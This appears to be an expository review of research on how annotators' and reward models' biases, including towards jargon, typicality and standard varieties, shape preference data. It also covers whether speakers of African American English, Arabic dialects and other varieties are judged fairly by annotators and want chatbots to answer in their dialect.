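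The reward models matched people on lists but gave far too much weight to length and jargon. One reason may be the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with expertise, so a preference for expert answers can look like a preference for jargon. A reward model that learns this association will favour jargon even where it adds nothing. Across the five features in the study, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Part of the gap may come from the fact that different people labelled Skywork and took part in the experiment.

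The other two features were vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The reward models picked the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and contradicted the researchers' majority choice on more than half the pairs.

The instruction used to make GPT-4o sycophantic allowed it to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. An AAE answer to an AAE question also mirrors the user's language, so a developer who used this instruction to train flattery out of a model might train out dialect as well.

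### The pull of familiar text

One explanation for shared preferences is that people like text that is easy to read. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. They have also found a *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like things more after meeting them often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that such tendencies give annotators a *typicality bias*, a preference for conventional text. They add it to the usual score as a separate term:

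$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is. The middle term uses the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, would write the answer. Typical text gets a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ measures the bias, and a positive value means the more typical of two equally good answers tends to win. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.

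To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, in which annotators rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per *token* (a word or piece of a word).

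The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of winning rises by 17 to 19 points, from roughly 41% to 59%, as the gap in predictability moves from one standard deviation against it to one standard deviation in its favour. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

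*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias does in training. Putting the biased score into the ideal solution for reinforcement learning gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, training makes answers that were already likely even more likely. Suppose the two bread answers are equally good and the starting model is four times as likely to write the standard one. After training, it is $4^{\gamma}$ times as likely to do so, which is about 11,000 times with $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

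That figure is far too high, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of 0.57 is for the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 20 tokens, $\alpha$ should be 0.57/20, or about 0.03. The exponent is then about 1.3, which makes the standard answer about six times as likely, rather than four times. The typicality bias would still push the model gently towards the standard variety.

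It is also unclear how much of $\alpha$ is bias. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and a muddled answer is both hard to predict and unhelpful. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had this problem when they tried to make short stories less predictable without making them worse. They read eight pairs of stories, four of them chosen for a wide gap in predictability, without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones.

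The same study casts some doubt on whether preference data is the main reason trained models write conventionally. It followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through DPO. As measured by an outside base model, the first family's stories became 9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning, and the second family's became 25% less surprising. After DPO, the reductions were 7% and 24%, so DPO added nothing on this measure. On another measure, which compares each family's trained model with its own base model, the stories kept growing more familiar through DPO. The narrowing therefore probably has several causes, and much of it can happen before the model is trained on any preference pairs.

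How familiar a dialect is depends on the annotator, but the estimate of $\alpha$ uses one base model to measure familiarity for all of them. If annotators have all read mostly the standard variety, familiarity gives them a shared bias towards it. An annotator who grew up with AAE may find "be working slow" just as easy to read, and a panel with both kinds of reader would then have divided tastes. A single average value of $\alpha$ cannot show whether a panel has a shared bias or divided tastes.

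### The "delve" experiments

Words that chatbots overuse can help test whether annotators' own English shapes a model's style. In the biomedical database PubMed, use of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had surged without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The journalist Alex Hern had suggested that the words might be common in the English of the people who supply feedback, for instance in Nigeria.

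Juzek and Ward looked for support in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the idea, because most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus. "Delve" appeared once or twice per million words in the news and Wikipedia texts that Juzek and Ward also checked, so even if a variety used it three times as often, there would be only a handful of examples.

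They then ran an experiment with 201 people in India. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of 30 scientific papers, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In half of the pairs, "delve" or a form of it appeared in the first sentence. Participants saw five of these pairs among other material and chose the abstract they preferred. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained.

Overall, participants leaned slightly against the overused words, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse, which would hide any preference for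 the words themselves.

Their second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided both problems. They compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which includes DPO, and listed the words whose use had grown. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. They had the trained model write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and discarded any that contained the 21 notorious words. From the rest, they picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that used many of the newly favoured words and one that used few.

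This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After exclusions, mostly of people who failed attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time. They chose it only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because the word stood out, as "delve" had.

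The evidence for even this small lean is weaker than the significance tests suggest. A simple test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this grouping and reported a highly significant result, but they tested whether the average differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 points, so 50% is well within the margin of error.

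If the lean is real, agreement statistics would be almost useless for detecting it. Two people who each independently choose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time agree on 50.1% of pairs, compared with 50% if they had no preference. Yet training can magnify a lean of this size. It corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.096, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal solution multiplies the ratio of the word-rich abstract's probability to its rival's by 2.6.

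Neither experiment shows that annotators favoured the words because of their own variety of English. The first took place in India and the second mostly in Africa, but they used different words and produced their abstracts differently, so a comparison of their results provides little evidence about the participants. Neither had a comparison group in a country such as the United States. Juzek and Ward list age, location, dialect and the task as explanations they cannot yet separate. Annotators hurrying through unfamiliar text may take an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they grew up. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would need to show the same pairs to speakers of several varieties, under the same time pressure, and to know which words are ordinary in each.

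## Who can judge text written in a dialect

An annotator who doesn't know habitual "be" may reject the AAE answer to the bread question because they misread it, which is a failure of *competence* in the dialect. Another may understand the answer and still mark it down for not being in standard English, which is *prejudice*. Both annotators vote for A, but a short note on AAE grammar might change only the first annotator's vote.

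An annotator who does not know a dialect well can take a text to mean the opposite of what its writer intended. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, give the example of a phrase that wishes someone good health in Levantine Arabic but means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic.

### Why a bigger panel does not help

Suppose AAE speakers would pick B on the bread pair, but the developer recruits from a pool of people who each have only a 40% chance of picking it. Adding annotators makes the majority verdict worse:

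| Annotators from the same pool | Chance that the majority picks B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

Adding more votes averages out annotators' individual quirks but not a leaning they share. This is true whether they lean towards A because they misread the dialect or because they dislike it.

The one exception is a pool in which a tenth of the annotators speak the dialect and the rest guess at random. Each vote then has a 55% chance of being right, and the majority of a large enough panel will be right. Accuracy would rise slowly, though, from 57% with three annotators to about 84% with 101. People who can't follow a text also rarely guess at random. A false friend like the Levantine blessing misleads all Moroccan readers in the same direction, and an annotator who understands only one of two answers will probably choose that one.

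### The Arabic dialectness study

Arabic's regional dialects differ so much that a speaker of one may not be competent to judge text in another. Bergman and Diab compare the distance between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that between Spanish and Romanian. Yet dataset builders often assign texts to Arabic speakers at random, regardless of which dialect each one speaks.

*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examines whether annotators agree less on more dialectal text. It uses the *Arabic Level of Dialectness* (ALDi), a score that a trained model gives to each sentence, from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal text. The score does not identify the dialect.

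Keleg and colleagues found 15 suitable datasets from nine collections of tweets and online comments, some of which had labels for several tasks. Most texts had three annotators. For each dataset, the researchers sorted the texts into ten bins by ALDi score and calculated the share of texts in each bin on which all the annotators agreed.

In twelve of the datasets, annotators judged what a text said or did, such as whether it was offensive or sarcastic. In eight of those twelve, full agreement became less common as dialectness rose, and the correlation was strong and statistically significant. In the other three datasets, annotators had to name the dialect, and their agreement was high on strongly dialectal sentences. Two of these three included "Modern Standard Arabic" as a label, so annotators also agreed on the least dialectal sentences and agreed least on those in between. The third allowed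 only dialect labels, and agreement was lowest on nearly standard sentences.

Both patterns make sense if annotators understand some dialects better than others. A sentence full of Moroccan words is easy to recognise as Moroccan, but those words make it hard for an Iraqi to tell whether the sentence is sarcastic.

Eight out of twelve is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the eight datasets came from only five collections, and three of the datasets are different labels for the same tweets. Full agreement also doesn't correct for chance, and some labels are more common in standard text. In one of the sarcasm datasets, the writers labelled their own sentences, and they meant only 16 of 482 sentences in Modern Standard Arabic (3%) to be sarcastic, compared with 131 of 520 in Egyptian and related dialects (25%). Three annotators who always answered "not sarcastic" to standard text would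 agree on every sentence and be right about nearly all of them.

Keleg and colleagues partly answer this objection by splitting the texts by majority label. Agreement consistently fell as dialectness rose among texts labelled neutral, inoffensive or not sarcastic. A reader has to understand a whole comment to be sure it contains no insult, but can spot an insult from one familiar word. One comment with an ALDi score of 0.98 contained the standard Arabic for "you insect", and all three annotators marked it as hate speech. They may have understood little else, so their agreement is weak evidence that they read the comment correctly.

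### Checking the annotators' own dialects

Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the annotators spoke, which is the study's main gap. Keleg (2025) suggests in a later paper, *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, that missing cultural knowledge could also explain the fall in agreement. He recalls two quotations from Egyptian films, used sarcastically, that a dataset had labelled as hate speech. An annotator could understand every word of such a line without recognising the film.

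Bergman and Diab compared the decisions of annotators in Morocco with those of experts on each of ten Arab countries, using about 3,000 Facebook posts per country. The Moroccan annotators matched the experts best on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They also needed more evidence before deleting a Moroccan post than one from any other country except Saudi Arabia. Bergman and Diab suggest that the annotators either understood the jokes and idioms that made Moroccan posts harmless or gave their own group the benefit of the doubt. The annotators may also have matched the Moroccan experts best because those experts were the most consistent with one another (92%, against 64% for the Egyptian experts), which made them easier to match.

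*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) used a better standard of correctness, because the writers of its 1,400 sentences had said whether they were being sarcastic. Annotators generally detected sarcasm best in their own dialect or in Egyptian, which is familiar across the region from films and television. But there were only 22 annotators, including one Gulf speaker, and some results did not fit this pattern. Maghrebi speakers who said they did not know Levantine detected sarcasm in it better than those who said they did. Native speakers were also unreliable at recognising their own dialect in writing. Levantine speakers correctly identified 29% of Levantine sentences and labelled 40% of them as Gulf.

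For a newer dataset, described in *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were sexist. Within each dialect, the ALDi score was not significantly associated with disagreement. The competence explanation predicts this, but the comparison is across studies with different tasks, and Bazaid and Zubiaga checked only 430 to 465 comments per dialect. In Bangla, too, distance from the standard variety does not predict how much speakers of a dialect agree. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports that Noakhali and Barisal are about equally close to Standard Bangla, but annotators agreed less on Noakhali.

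People who understand a text equally well can still disagree about whether it is sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were matched to the dialect, but they split on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments. Slips explain only part of this, because annotators repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of the 96 comments they saw twice. If all three annotators had the same settled view of every comment, that rate of inconsistency would produce splits on about 10% of comments. The repeated comments may have been easier than average, but the gap is large. The three Moroccan annotators differed most, with one calling 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

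### Telling annotators which dialect they are reading

Sap, Card and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in English, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They first found that in an existing collection of about 25,000 tweets, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on these labels flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that the annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English associated with White users. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a separate team found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

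A correlation like this could arise because the AAE tweets in the collection really were ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each under three conditions, with different workers in each:

- The control group saw only the tweet.
- The dialect group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race.
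- The race group had instructions to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect.

Everyone answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The averages for AAE tweets were:

| | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

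The control and dialect groups differed significantly on the question about anyone, but not on the question about the workers themselves. The workers' estimates of how other people would react changed most. If the workers had misread the tweets and the information had corrected them, their own reactions should have softened too.

Telling people that a tweet is in AAE may help them interpret its words, but it may also make them careful not to look prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The dialect condition also mentioned race, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect. Since about three quarters of the workers were White, it also provides little evidence of how AAE speakers would have judged the same tweets. It does show that a label can depend on information that isn't in the text.

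### Traits of the annotator and features of the text

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. This is the most direct evidence for prejudice, because unfamiliarity with AAE might explain harsh ratings of AAE but would not explain lenient ratings of anti-Black language.

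For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three African American AAE speakers and nine non-speakers labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in AAE features. The speakers agreed more with each other about anger, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.50 for the non-speakers. They also saw more emotion overall, except that non-speakers saw more disgust in the AAE-rich tweets.

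Of the features the researchers measured, completive "done", as in "she done left already", had the strongest association with the speakers' labels, and the n-word had the strongest association with the non-speakers' labels. This may reflect a difference in competence, with speakers responding to grammar and non-speakers to profanity, but someone who associates Black speech with hostility would react to the n-word in the same way. With only three speakers, it is also hard to tell how much of the pattern is particular to those three people.

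Larger samples give reason for caution about group averages. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did. *Who and What?* reanalysed these data, about 13,000 ratings by 262 people, and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. The reanalysis accounted for some individuals being consistently stricter than others. Otherwise, a few strict people who each rate dozens of comments can make their whole group look strict.

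Several combinations of annotator trait and text feature had clear effects in the reanalysis. For example, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. Competence in a dialect should have a similar effect, with speakers and non-speakers differing in their ratings of dialect text in particular. But such effects may not carry over to new annotators. When the researchers split another dataset into two halves, with similar annotators judging the same comments in each, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

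### What carries over to preference pairs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labels on single texts. An annotator who can't follow a dialect will have the same trouble with a preference pair, but the effect on agreement depends on where the dialect appears. The middle column below is a prediction from the studies of single texts, not a finding:

| Where the dialect appears | What non-speakers will probably do | Effect on their agreement |
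|---|---|---|
| Only in the prompt | Misjudge what the user wanted | Lower if they guess differently |
| In both answers | Guess, or rely on a few familiar words | Lower |
| In one answer | Choose the answer they can read | Higher |

The last row matters most for the bread pair. In the Arabic data, low agreement on dialectal text was the warning sign. But when annotators compare a dialect answer with a standard one, those who don't speak the dialect can easily use it as a cue, and they may agree more as the dialect gets stronger. A search for low agreement would miss these pairs, as it would miss other shared biases.

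Recognising a dialect and evaluating text written in it are different skills, even for its speakers. In 82% of cases in *DialectLLM* (2026), all three native speakers or linguists on a panel agreed on whether a dialect feature was present. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.747 on whether a text was in AAE, but only 0.188 on whether it was appropriate. In *DiaLLM* (2026), raters judged the output of models adapted to varieties of English. They agreed most on which output was more strongly marked as dialect, and their agreement was near chance on two other tasks. The differences between outputs were small there, which may be the only reason agreement was low.

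Preference datasets often include too few speakers of a dialect to test who can judge text written in it. Of the 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset designed to represent many cultures, Keleg counts 14 who described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab. Sending dialect items to people who speak the dialect can improve the judgements, but it only guarantees that those people are competent in the dialect.

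### Speakers who call their own dialect incorrect

Imagine an annotator who grew up speaking AAE, understands both bread answers and picks A because B is "incorrect". Whether the vote is an error, a bias or a preference depends on what the annotator means:

| Meaning of "incorrect" | What the vote is |
|---|---|
| B breaks the rules of AAE | A factual error, since habitual "be" follows a rule |
| A teacher would mark B wrong | Probably true, but an answer to a different question |
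| B is an inferior way to talk | Prejudice, though the annotator is a speaker |
| B is the wrong way for a chatbot to talk to me | A preference |

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators judged continuations of tweets in African American English (AAE). They tended to disagree that the human-written continuations sounded like something a Black American would say, but to agree that the model-written ones did. The annotators may not all have spoken AAE, but sharing a background with the writers did not determine their judgements.

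One test is to explain the grammar to the annotator and ask again. A switch to B suggests that the first vote was label noise, but the explanation may also have signalled which answer the researcher wanted, as the mention of race may have done in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. If the annotator still chooses A, the test rules out the factual error but can't separate prejudice from preference, since both can persist after reflection.

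One argument for discounting the vote, even if it is stable, is that the annotator may have learned to dislike B from years of correction at school, and a model trained on the vote would pass that stigma on to other speakers. The argument against is that past experience shapes most tastes, and a developer who discards this one replaces the annotator's own choice with a theory about the annotator.

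Who can judge the text should depend on what the developer asked the annotator. If the developer asked which answer is correct, the annotator has made a mistake about African American English (AAE), and a linguist can overrule it. If the developer asked which answer the annotator would rather receive, no one else is better placed to say, wherever that preference came from. But the annotator can speak only for themselves, not for other AAE speakers.

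## Whether a good answer should be in the user's dialect

Suppose a developer hires only AAE speakers to judge the bread pair, so that everyone on the panel can read both answers. B, the answer in AAE, might now seem certain to win. That expectation rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People like to be addressed in their own variety.
2. The model can write that variety authentically.
3. The setting suits it.

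If all three hold, an answer in the user's dialect is better than the same answer in the standard variety. Research on human conversation gives the first premise some support. People often shift towards each other's way of speaking, which linguists call *accommodation*. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that clients trust professionals more when the two share a background. This effect may not carry over to chatbots, which have no background to share.

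### What dialect speakers chose

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, expected people to prefer an agent that used their own variety of English. They recruited 498 AAE speakers, all Black Americans, and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ communities in the United States. In a *within-subject design*, each participant tried both an agent that used Standard American English and one that used the participant's own variety.

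Before meeting each agent, participants watched a short video. They were then asked ten deliberately difficult questions about the video, such as how many rings a woman was wearing. The agent gave only the opening of an answer, such as "Of course, I think it's…", and participants decided whether to use its response or work out the answer themselves. They never saw the rest, so they could judge its answers only by their opening words.

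The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which measures them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Standard agent, 0.44 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard agent, 0.19 | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard agent, 0.20 | No significant difference |
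| Less frustration | Standard agent, 0.21 | Standard agent, 0.25 |
| Choosing to use the agent's response | Standard agent, 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Sense of warmth and human contact | No significant difference | Slang agent, 0.23 |

These figures come from the roughly 400 people in each group who said one agent definitely used their variety and the other did not use it at all.

The AAE speakers' preference for the standard agent was clear but far from unanimous. If each speaker chose one of the two agents, a *d* of 0.44 means that 61% to 70% chose the standard one, depending on how the researchers calculated *d*, and at least 30% chose the AAE one.

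When AAE speakers explained their choices, they most often described the standard agent as easy to understand (15.6% of comments), formal (11.6%) or reliable (5.4%). In about 9% of comments, participants said the AAE agent resonated with them, and one wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it unnatural or unserious, and one said it sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". A few objected to a machine using AAE at all, especially if its programmers were not Black.

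Queer slang speakers were warmer towards their agent. Nearly a third of their comments, such as "I enjoy being called diva!", expressed positive emotions, although some speakers found the slang excessive or mocking. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differ because many people learn AAE at home as their first variety, while most people pick up Queer slang later. On this view, an outsider who uses AAE intrudes on something more personal. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the two agents' scripts also differed in quality and tone.

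An earlier study, *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023), showed people in the United States messages with AAE grammar and asked whether automatic reply suggestions should adapt to dialect. Similar shares answered "always" and "never". Supporters thought people should be able to match each other's language, while opponents preferred "correct" English or feared that a system would make false assumptions about the user. The AAE speakers leaned more towards adapting, but there were only 14 of them, so a few answers could account for the difference. Suggested replies also differ from a chatbot's answers because they are sent under the user's own name.

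### Whether the AAE was authentic

The result from Basoah and colleagues is evidence against the first premise only if the AAE agent was a fair example of AAE. Its lines were scripted. GPT-4 translated a set of standard openings, and panels of five people then picked the dialect that each translation most resembled. A line passed if at least four of the five picked AAE. The panellists could come from any background, and the test measured whether a line was recognisable, which a caricature often is. Some of the resulting pairs were:

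| AAE agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|
| Fa sho, I feel like it's… | Of course, I think it's… |
| A'ight, I'd say it's… | Good day, I would answer it's… |
| Fa sho, kinda certain it's… | Of course, I'm fairly certain it's… |
| Yo, I'm kinda sure it be… | Hello there, I'm somewhat confident it's… |

Much of the difference here is slang and respelling, so a participant who disliked the AAE agent may have disliked its casual style. "Kinda certain" also sounds less sure than "fairly certain", which could reduce trust in an agent whatever its dialect. The last line introduced answers to questions such as which player caught the most passes, but habitual "be" doesn't fit the result of a single game. An AAE speaker could reject that line because they know the grammar.

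The bread pair has none of these faults. Its two answers are equally confident and plain, and the "be" is in the right place, so the preference for the standard agent may not apply to it.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* provides a more direct test of authenticity. Besides the tweets mentioned earlier, its 228 Black American annotators judged continuations of interview answers. They didn't know whether a person or a model had produced each continuation, and rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2. The average ratings for AAE texts included:

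| Statement | Human | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: contains AAE features | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Interviews: sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Interviews: sounds like someone making fun of Black speech | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Tweets: sounds like someone making fun of Black speech | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

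On average, annotators accepted the models' AAE as authentic and mostly did not find it mocking. The exception was Llama 3's tweets, which scored significantly worse than the human ones. The models' interview answers also seemed to contain more AAE than real speech, which may mean the models were overdoing it. One Mixtral passage respelled nearly every other word ("real hard fo' me tuh concentrate"), and an annotator strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery.

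The researchers also helped the models by giving them examples of real AAE, because without examples the models often ignored the instruction, refused or lost track of the conversation. A chatbot answering an AAE question in ordinary use has only the question to work from. However, these models were from 2024, and newer ones may well write AAE better. Of the three premises, technical progress is most likely to strengthen authenticity.

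Better imitation would not satisfy everyone. Basoah and colleagues argue that using AAE is tied to belonging to a community, and that a machine can't belong to one, so even a flawless imitation could seem like appropriation. This objection challenges the assumption, missing from the three premises, that the speaker is entitled to use the dialect. It is unclear how many AAE speakers share the objection. Researchers tagged only 1.4% of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the agent disrespectful, but participants were explaining a choice in their own words, and people who shared the objection may have given a different reason. In the annotation study, the average annotator disagreed that they would be offended if a chatbot produced the text, again except for Llama 3's tweets.

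### Formal and casual settings

A dialect answer can be welcome and well written but still out of place. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* also surveyed 104 Black Americans about situations that included professional and personal assistants, customer service, teaching, and the automatic completion of emails and text messages. For each, they could choose that the system should:

- always use the standard variety;
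- always use AAE;
- detect the user's variety and match it;
- let the user switch between the two;
- do whatever works, since they had no preference.

More people chose the standard variety or a switch than the other options. They favoured the standard variety for formal uses such as email and were more open to African American English (AAE) in casual ones. They found automatic matching of the user's dialect more acceptable for text messages, where the system would complete the user's own words.

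Many people want the switch, but preference data can't easily record that. Someone who wants to decide when a chatbot uses AAE may not prefer either A or B in the bread pair, but has to pick one. The label then records a preference for one variety, although the person wanted to control when each is used.

The bread question also leaves the setting unclear. It concerns a home kitchen, which suggests a casual exchange, but some people regard any conversation with a chatbot as formal. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, one AAE speaker liked the standard agent because it sounded "like an actual AI". Such expectations may come partly from the chatbots people have used. Finch and colleagues point out that chatbots have mostly used the standard variety and that preferences might change if people encountered others. But if developers train on today's choices, people will have fewer chances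 to encounter chatbots that use other varieties.

### Text and voice

Finch and colleagues compared written and spoken chatbots. They took 100 ten-turn conversations from an existing collection, covering customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. They then had three language models translate the chatbot's turns into light, medium or heavy AAE. University students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated each chatbot on measures such as warmth, trustworthiness and whether they would want to use it. Twelve students judged the written versions and eight judged the spoken ones.

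In writing, the standard-English chatbot had the best average score on every quality, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Scores generally fell as the amount of AAE rose. In speech, when both chatbots used standard wording, the one with an African American voice scored higher on every quality than the one with a standard voice. With light AAE wording, the African American voice still conveyed more warmth and a greater sense of similarity than the standard voice, but heavy AAE again scored badly.

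One explanation is that people can convey a dialect through their accent when they speak, while a written chatbot has to convey it through spelling. The heavy versions had more than three phonetic respellings per turn on average, and Finch and colleagues think these made the language seem exaggerated and offensive. The bread answer in AAE uses standard spelling, so it is closer to the light versions, which scored better.

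The contrast between text and voice is only suggestive. The researchers generated each voice from a short clip of one speaker, so the judges may have preferred that particular woman's voice to the other speaker's. Each group had few judges, and they rated other people's conversations rather than their own.

German dialects also live mainly in speech. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 people who spoke German dialects or related regional languages. Just over half described their dialect as only spoken and poorly suited to writing, although two thirds wrote it at least occasionally. They rated possible technologies for their dialect, and the shares who would find each one useful were:

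| | Understands the dialect | Answers in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Dialect answers were more popular from voice assistants than from chatbots, but the gap was even wider for the ability to understand dialect. The survey is therefore not evidence that people want dialect answers particularly in speech. They may simply find voice assistants more useful.

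The difference between the columns is more informative, because it shows that many people who want to use their own dialect with a machine do not need it to reply in that dialect. Several worried that it would get their local variety wrong. On the bread question, answer A shows that the chatbot understood the AAE, so a user who wanted only to be understood has no reason to prefer B.

Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognised as a language, were keener than other respondents in Germany and Austria on chatbots that answer in their variety. The sample probably overstates enthusiasm, because 35% of respondents were active in preserving their dialect, and this group was more favourable towards written dialect answers. Blaschke and colleagues also asked whether a tool would be useful, and respondents could say yes without preferring its answers to standard ones.

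### A lighter version of the dialect

An answer can use some features of the user's dialect without imitating it fully. For *DialectLLM*, linguists and native speakers went through a catalogue of grammatical features found in English dialects and marked which ones people in their country use and which ones an AI model should use in its answers. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the features for models.

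The researchers then produced two versions of each answer. Both used local spelling and vocabulary, but one included grammar that users might produce, while the other used only grammar the linguists had approved for models. In an Australian example, both versions have "car parks" and "travellers", but only the user-style version has "youse" and "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals".

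Native speakers of six varieties compared 100 pairs each. On average, they preferred the lighter version in 81% of pairs and the user-style version in 4%, and had no clear preference in the rest. Preference for the lighter version ranged from 99% of pairs for Irish English to 53% for Indian English, where annotators had no clear preference in 41%.

This is strong evidence against copying every feature of a user's speech, but what it shows about preferences is limited. The user-style answers applied many features at once, so they may have sounded less natural than any real speaker. The instructions may also have influenced the annotators. The guidelines for a companion comparison stated that users might use nonstandard constructions but that the model "generally should not". If the annotators had the same guidance here, some of the 81% reflects that guidance rather than their own preferences.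 Neither version was in Standard American English, so the comparison can't show whether people would have liked a standard answer even better.

A lighter version is also harder to define for AAE, which was not among the varieties tested. An answer can be recognizably Australian with "colour" and "car park" while keeping standard grammar. AAE mostly shares its spelling with Standard American English, and much of what distinguishes it in writing is grammar, so answer B without its AAE grammar would be the same as answer A.

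### What recruiting dialect speakers can change

None of these studies had AAE speakers compare two answers to an AAE question that differed only in grammar. Basoah and colleagues put their questions in standard English, and Finch and colleagues left the user's side of the conversation untranslated. Both tested whether AAE speakers like a chatbot that uses AAE, which is not quite the same as whether they like one that uses AAE in reply to their own AAE. Their results make a large majority for B unlikely, but aren't enough to predict the vote on the bread pair.

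Recruiting AAE speakers as annotators would still remove one source of disagreement, which is unfamiliarity with the dialect. They would rarely mistake habitual "be" for a grammatical error, and they could tell good AAE from a bad imitation, which most other annotators can't. Recruiting them would only partly remove prejudice, since some speakers also regard their dialect as improper English.

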